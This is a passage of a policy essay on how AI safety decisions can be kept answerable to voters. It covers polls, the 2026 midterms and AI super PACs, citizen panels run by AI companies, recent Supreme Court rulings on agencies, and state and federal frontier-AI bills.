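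But most people who speak at AI conferences don't work on safety, and Pew's experts may be more optimistic than the staff of a safety institute. The comparison therefore suggests that AI experts in general are not unusually cautious, but it doesn't show whether safety specialists are. It is also two years old, and since then the heads of several leading companies have asked for a slowdown.

Safety specialists and the public may also fear different things. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Paul Christiano's main worry, loss of control, belongs with the autonomous agents. A safety institute that assigned most of its testers to loss of control would prioritize the danger that fewer people rank first.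 It might have good reasons, since the testers know things that respondents don't, but it should have to explain them.

### Why 86% is not a mandate

People readily agree to things that require no sacrifice from them. Quinnipiac's question included a drawback, slower AI development, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so many respondents would have seen the slowdown as a benefit.

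The risk of falling behind China is a harder test of public support for caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). But the careful option, as Balara describes it, did not mention that choosing it might mean losing the lead. A September 2026 Politico poll did raise that possibility. In that poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

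In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported safety standards and 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 55% must have given both answers. Legislatures have to choose between such goals, but the poll doesn't show which one these respondents would give up if they had to.

Small changes in a question also move the results a good deal:

- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found in October 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" in advanced AI development until it was proven safe, according to Public Citizen. Quinnipiac offered four options and found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people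 who say yes to a pause seem to prefer something milder when a pollster offers it.
- Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area. Quinnipiac put opposition at 65% that March. Annenberg let people say they were neutral, and 30% did, which probably explains much of the gap.

Campaigners on either side could mislead people with an accurate figure from these polls, because "Two thirds want a pause" and "most people don't want to stop" are both defensible headlines.

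Voters disagree about who should regulate AI. When Fox News asked them in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Voters overwhelmingly supported caution, but fewer than a third chose any one regulator. The industry might do worse now, since Quinnipiac found that by September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

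The word "independent" in the Quinnipiac question hides the same disagreement. Someone who supports independent standards might be thinking of a federal agency, a university laboratory or a body like SAFA, the companies' planned standards authority. Verasight's results suggest that SAFA would struggle to win public support, since 43% of Americans thought rules drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies and only 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Some pollsters do name a body. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a survey in which voters in political battlegrounds favoured a new federal agency to regulate AI. That result is much more useful to a legislator, though respondents did not have to decide what the agency could forbid, who would run it or what it would cost.

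Democrats and Republicans also agree less on the means of AI policy than on its goals. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

A poll can show politicians that doing nothing is unpopular, or embarrass a president who claims public support. Authorisation requires more than a poll, because somebody has to grant a particular power to a particular body and be accountable for that decision.

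### AI in the 2026 midterms

Elections do give voters power, and Americans had a chance to use it in the midterms of 3 November 2026, but AI safety was not a leading issue. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

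*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But when the pollsters asked voters how much they cared about 13 issues, AI came last. An organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety, commissioned the poll. That makes the low ranking more believable, because the group had reason to hope for a high one.

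Voters did care about data centres, which can raise electricity prices. On election day they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Those votes had legal effect and may slow the industry down, but they were about land and power supplies, so a safety institute can't use them to decide which models to worry about.

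Two networks of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates) tried to make AI regulation matter more. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

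AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about 42% of it for or against Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI who came second in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million.

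Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it. It also doesn't show that the industry's money decided the race, since Bores's side spent nearly twice as much. If anything, the race suggests that both leading candidates thought AI safety was popular with Democrats in that part of New York.

After the primaries, the networks became more careful. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans supported by either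 network in the closest races also lost, so party probably mattered more than AI.

A voter who wanted AI to slow down had no obvious way to vote for that. President Trump had threatened companies that tried to slow down, and Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI. But only 23% trusted Democrats more than Republicans on AI, while 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The new Congress has authority to legislate on AI because it was elected, but it can't plausibly claim that voters told it what the laws should say.

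### Asking citizens directly

Citizen panels are meant to make up for some of these weaknesses. Organisers bring together a group that resembles the population and ask it one question, so members don't have to weigh AI against other concerns, such as the price of groceries. In the better panels, members also hear from experts and argue with each other before they answer.

Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried something like this in 2023. At the time Anthropic trained its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for the model to follow, which its own staff had compiled. The experiment worked in four steps:

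1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans who were roughly representative of the country.
2. Participants proposed principles on an online platform and voted on each other's proposals. They produced more than 1,100 statements and about 38,000 votes.
3. The organisers kept statements that had support across different groups of opinion, removed duplicates and reworded the rest slightly for training.
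4. Anthropic trained a research model on the result and compared it with one trained on the company's own list.

The public's list of principles and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's list did about as well in language and mathematics as the one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, on respecting the needs of people with disabilities, in training a model it released. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

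In the third step, the organisers kept only what most groups agreed on, which meant dropping the questions that divided people. This is a sensible way to write instructions for a chatbot that everybody will use. But people disagree on the hardest questions about AI safety, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress, so somebody still has to settle those.

In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the start that, at least for the time being, the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions. In January 2024 it described the results and said it would form a team to build on them. In August 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its own rulebook, found that the two largely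 agreed, and decided for itself which changes to make.

Neither company asked its participants whether it should build more powerful models, or how fast.

### How much power the panels had

The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, grades such exercises from 0 to 5 by how much decision power the organiser hands over. At level 1 citizens only advise, at level 2 the organiser keeps a veto, and from level 3 the citizens' decision is binding. At level 4 the organiser also loses control of the timing, because an agreed event, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process.

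Here is roughly where the two companies' exercises belong, along with two that governments commissioned:

| Process | Who could overrule the citizens | What came of it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | The company | A research model, and one principle in a released model | 1 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | The company | Ten experiments and a later survey | 1 at most |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | The government and parliament | A weaker law in 2021 | About 2 as promised, 1 in practice |
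| Irish assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | Parliament | A referendum in 2018 that changed the constitution | 1 |

The French convention shows how a panel can lose power after it reports. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations, but the 150 citizens had no way to hold him to this. Ter-Minassian reports that most of the proposals never took effect in their original form, and that the government's 2021 climate law watered down several important ones.

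Critics object that panels run by AI companies give the companies legitimacy without giving anyone else power. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in 1969, about consultations with poor neighbourhoods. She thought that people with power could use such consultations to claim they had considered every side while deciding as before. An AI company could likewise cite its thousand participants when people question its democratic mandate.

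The argument Ovadya and colleagues make to companies for adopting panels makes this worry more serious. They say democratic processes would cost a company much less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under antitrust law or losing the public's trust. This argument may persuade a chief executive, but it also suggests that a company might adopt a panel partly to avoid a law.

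They reply that early exercises, though imperfect, build the skill that more powerful ones will need. Because handing binding power to a badly run panel would be risky, they want organisers to check first whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can bind itself to the outcome. They also intend the scale to guard against empty consultation, since a company that claims to be democratic has to say which level it has reached.

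This is a fair defence of starting at level 1, but it gets weaker the longer a company stays there. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their first exercises more than three years ago. A company that intends to go further could commit now to a level 2 process on one narrow question, such as how its models discuss elections, and publish its reasons whenever it uses the veto.

Ireland's experience suggests that the level matters less than who receives the advice. Its assembly of 99 citizens and a chair could only make recommendations, but a parliamentary committee took them up, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018. Voters could have punished elected politicians for ignoring the assembly, whereas participants in a company's panel have no such vote if the company ignores them.

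## Legal ways to keep expert bodies answerable to voters

A legislature that gives experts some power over AI can attach legal conditions to that power. Lawmakers have tried most of these conditions on regulators of pollution, banking and consumer goods, so they know roughly what drawbacks each one has. But the US Supreme Court has recently given judges more say over what regulators may do and presidents more say over who the regulators are. Congress would have to account for both changes in any AI law.

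### Writing the aim into law

Legislators keep the most control when they decide a question themselves. Kornbluh describes a proposal by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under a proposal from two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the biggest AI companies would need an off switch that works for each of their most capable models. Experts would still have to judge whether a switch works, but Congress would have made the value judgment. However, precise laws quickly become outdated. For instance, an off switch would do little to stop a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

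A general aim lasts longer but leaves more discretion to whoever applies it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), treats precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This resembles the rule of the invented government that counted expected deaths, and it sets no limit on how large a possible disaster can be.

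The definition also doesn't explain how to compare deaths with money. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, the 100 expected deaths a year in the invented example would cost $1.3 billion, and a model that added $2 billion a year to the economy would pass even if it saved nobody. Some voters would accept that trade-off, but few would realise from the definition that it allows it.

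An aim can also fail because nobody knows how to measure it. Khan objects that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relies on test methods, loss-of-control metrics and certified assessors, none of which exist yet.

Congress can push an agency to act by setting a deadline and a default rule that applies if the agency misses it. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes, and banned the land disposal of wastes for which the agency missed its deadline. Kornbluh wants similar defaults for AI. In Europe, by contrast, late standards helped to postpone AI rules. But a harsh default punishes companies for officials' delays, so companies would have good reason to lobby for extensions.

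### Judges after Loper Bright

A clear aim restrains an agency only if someone can enforce it, usually by suing. From 1984, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of any unclear statute it was responsible for. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can also still expressly give an agency discretion to define a term or fill in details.

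The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, shows what this could mean for AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026 as one part of their earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers would have to treat loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed. The commentator thinks this covers any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Suppose officials read the bill the same way, but a company argues that it never lost control of a model that stayed within its own network. Before 2024 a judge would probably have accepted the officials' reading, but now the judge has to decide between the two.

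That judge may know little about sandboxes and, in a federal court, serves for life. But judicial review protects companies from officials who stretch a word's meaning to cover things Congress never considered. Judicial review is also slow. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached the courts in March 2026 and was still there in November. By then, the company had released several new models.

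### Who can dismiss the experts

Congress can require the Senate to confirm a regulatory agency's leaders, which lets elected senators question nominees in public and reject them. For ninety years, Congress could also protect many of these leaders from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid presidents from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without a cause such as neglect of duty.

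The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that an agency uses that power when it makes rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. The majority concluded that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who run such an agency. The decision directly concerned only the FTC, but the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

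The Court made one clear exception and left several questions open:

- The Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court left Governor Lisa Cook in her post while she challenges her dismissal. It upheld the governors' protection because of the country's distinct tradition of independent central banking. Congress can't use this exception to create an independent AI regulator inside the Fed, because the Court also said that Congress may not give the Fed powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, as Jones Day (2026) points out.
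- Specialised courts. The Court did not decide whether Congress may still protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court.
- Lower officials and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If she is right, a president might be able to dismiss an individual AI tester over an unwelcome result.

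Even if an American version of the Model Inspection Office met all of Tucker's conditions, it could no longer protect its members with fixed terms, because it would have the power to forbid companies to sell models. A president could dismiss members who refused to approve a popular model before an election, the problem Majone thought independence would solve.

Supporters of the ruling can reply that voters choose the president but not commissioners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in her dissent that Congress had created these agencies to base decisions on nonpartisan expertise. Justice Elena Kagan joined the dissent. Kagan's earlier defence of presidential control had covered only agencies that Congress hadn't made independent.

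Voters can't correct testers' priorities unless someone can dismiss the testers, but they also can't trust the findings if politicians can dismiss testers for reporting them. It would be sensible to let politicians set the standard and to protect the people who report whether a model meets it from being dismissed for their findings. After *Slaughter*, that is hard to arrange within a body that also enforces the standard.

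Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. These rules limit what a president's appointees can do, but they can't make a commission act. A deadlock would keep companies' models off the market if they needed the commission's approval, but would let a model through if the commission had to act to stop it.

Congress could also rely more on its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president can't dismiss. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give the GAO's head power to execute laws, so the GAO could expose a bad decision about an AI model but not reverse it. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether private AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

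*Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* weaken expert agencies. Congress could gain influence by writing more precise laws, but where its laws stay vague, judges and the president gain the most. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but worried that presidents now control the legislative and judicial powers Congress had given to independent agencies. He wanted those powers returned to Congress and the courts (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

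### Money, comment and publication

Congress can restrain an agency by cutting its budget, but cuts stop good tests along with bad ones. Neglect can also leave an agency underfunded. By Kornbluh's figures, the Food and Drug Administration spends about 200 times as much on overseeing drugs as the American testing centre gets for AI.

Kornbluh wants an AI agency to have its own source of money, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws on the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. That protects an agency from Congress, but its own leaders can still refuse the money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to draw any new money. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers, which it could spend without asking Congress again. The fees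 would be safer than voluntary industry funding because a company couldn't withhold them after a bad report.

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. This gives outsiders a chance to object and creates a record they can use in court. But the process often takes a year or more, and companies can afford to write the longest and most technical comments. Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give agencies six months to publish hazard levels and safeguards, which leaves little time for public comment.

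A duty to publish helps only if the published material is informative. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, companies would publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, and would have to justify any redactions. The public couldn't obtain the independent auditors' reports under freedom of information law, and would see only the testing centre's summaries of the auditors' overall findings. Those summaries might show, for example, that three companies had weak safeguards, without naming the companies.

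### Who picks the auditor

Legislators can require audits of models they can't inspect themselves, but companies may then shop around for a lenient auditor, as they might among Ball's private certifiers. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, the testing centre would license private auditors and each large developer would hire one. Auditors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the centre would have to revoke the licence of any auditor whose methods became obsolete. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor would risk little beyond its licence.

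The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have the government assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use. Assignment keeps companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators. It also gives considerable power to whoever makes the assignments, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that person.

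### Citizen suits and expiry dates

Many American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, or agencies that fail to do what the law requires. Kornbluh would allow such suits for AI. They would help most when officials don't want to enforce the law, though private groups would then choose many of the cases. The main obstacle is that federal courts hear suits only from people with a concrete injury, and fear of a future catastrophe would probably not qualify.

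State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, are a more promising alternative. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, they could request incident and audit reports and sue companies that broke the rules. But if the US Attorney General sued first, or stepped in later, the state's overlapping case would have to wait. A federal government friendly to a company could bring a weak case and settle it for a small sum, which would end the state's case too.

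An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law. It also lets Congress take back a power it has delegated without facing a presidential veto, because the power ends unless Congress renews it. The risk is that Congress lets a law lapse by accident. In October 2025, a law on sharing information about cyberattacks expired during a government shutdown despite having wide support.

### What California and New York passed

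California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and report on each new model before release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The attorney general can seek penalties.

The law lets companies decide how much risk to accept. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) found in July that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The committee recorded that by September the sponsors had dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. Legislators therefore knew when they voted that the bill left this decision to companies.

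New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety protocols, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act, unlike most comparable rules, doesn't protect whistleblowers. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but removed the ban, leaving companies to decide whether to release a model.

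Neither law requires developers to get approval before release. The Illinois legislature has gone further on verification by passing a bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### How the proposals divide the work

The newer proposals differ mainly in how much they leave officials to decide and how they would affect state laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the expert report in the table. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026.

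| Proposal | What legislators would settle | What officials or outside experts would do | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's framework | Three kinds of danger and a six-month deadline | Set hazard levels and safeguards; examine companies from inside | Not addressed |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy's bill | Testing, incident reports and liability for foreseeable injuries | Assign testers and check models | States could go further |
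| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | A list of catastrophic risks and a test of benefit against risk | License auditors; judge companies' frameworks | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Senate draft | A duty of care for AI companies | Block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| California expert report | A duty to prove that a model's shutdown mechanism works | Audit the largest labs continuously; order a dangerous model shut down | A plan for state law |

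Kelly's framework gives experts the most discretion. It lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks, but leaves agencies to decide how dangerous a model must be before each safeguard applies. Congress could keep more control by having the agencies propose these danger levels and then voting on them. The vote would take time, and members might weaken a level to please a company in their district, but voters would know which members were responsible.

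Giving officials the power to block a model would increase public control more than another reporting rule would, but Congress would have to specify when they may use it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that legislation should replace improvised executive action under powers not designed for frontier AI. If a statute let officials block any "unsafe" model without defining "unsafe", such action would be lawful but hardly more predictable.

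A federal law could also override existing state rules. In September 2026 a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to have government, not companies, set binding standards, and to let states add stricter ones. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if Congress overrides state laws and then fails to update its own, voters can't turn to their state legislatures instead.

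### Testing one draft for displacement

The Obernolte and Trahan draft is a good case for the three questions about delegation because it covers issues ranging from the definition of acceptable risk to an expiry date. Suppose Congress passed it unchanged, and a large company wanted to release a model that might help people make biological weapons.

Congress, an elected body, would have granted these powers knowingly, though it would have left the hardest comparison, between benefits and deaths, to a company and its auditor. Congress would have chosen the test of benefit against risk and the harms covered, which include a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people through weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control. Within those limits, the company would set its own risk thresholds. The Commerce Secretary could also set thresholds by regulation after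 public comment, but wouldn't have to. A private auditor would then judge whether the company's framework was adequate, using methods the auditor had proposed and the testing centre had approved.

The draft gives neither the auditor nor the centre the power to stop the release. A court could fine the company up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework or refusing the auditor access. But if the auditor recommended stronger safeguards, the company would only have to report what it had done in response, "if any". Unless the Commerce Secretary had set binding thresholds, the company could disagree with its auditor and release the model.

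Congress could see only part of how these people use their power. It would get yearly reports on the centre's work and, from 2028, anonymised information about incidents. State attorneys general could sign up to receive individual audit reports, but the draft does not give congressional committees the same right. A committee could ask the centre for the biological weapons audit or subpoena it, though a majority loyal to the president might prefer not to.

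Congress could take the power back more easily than with most American laws, because the main provisions expire after three years unless Congress renews them. But developers would have a year to hire their first auditors, so Congress would have at most two years of audits to judge. Letting the provisions expire would also end the reporting rules along with anything Congress disliked. To fix only one part, Congress would have to pass a new law.

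On these answers, the draft would delegate the choice rather than displace it, though it is weak on the second question. State legislatures would fare worse, because they would lose their power over model development for three years without having agreed to give it up, and couldn't recover it sooner by themselves. But Congress, not experts, would have taken that power, and the states would keep their laws on how people deploy and use AI.

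Congress could improve the draft with two small amendments, one giving its committees the same access to audit reports as state attorneys general, and another requiring the Commerce Secretary to set risk thresholds instead of merely allowing it. The FRONTIER Act partly makes the second change. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes minimum requirements that every large developer's framework would have to meet. According to the same summary, the bill would also let an under secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, which would free some developers from the rules without a vote in Congress.
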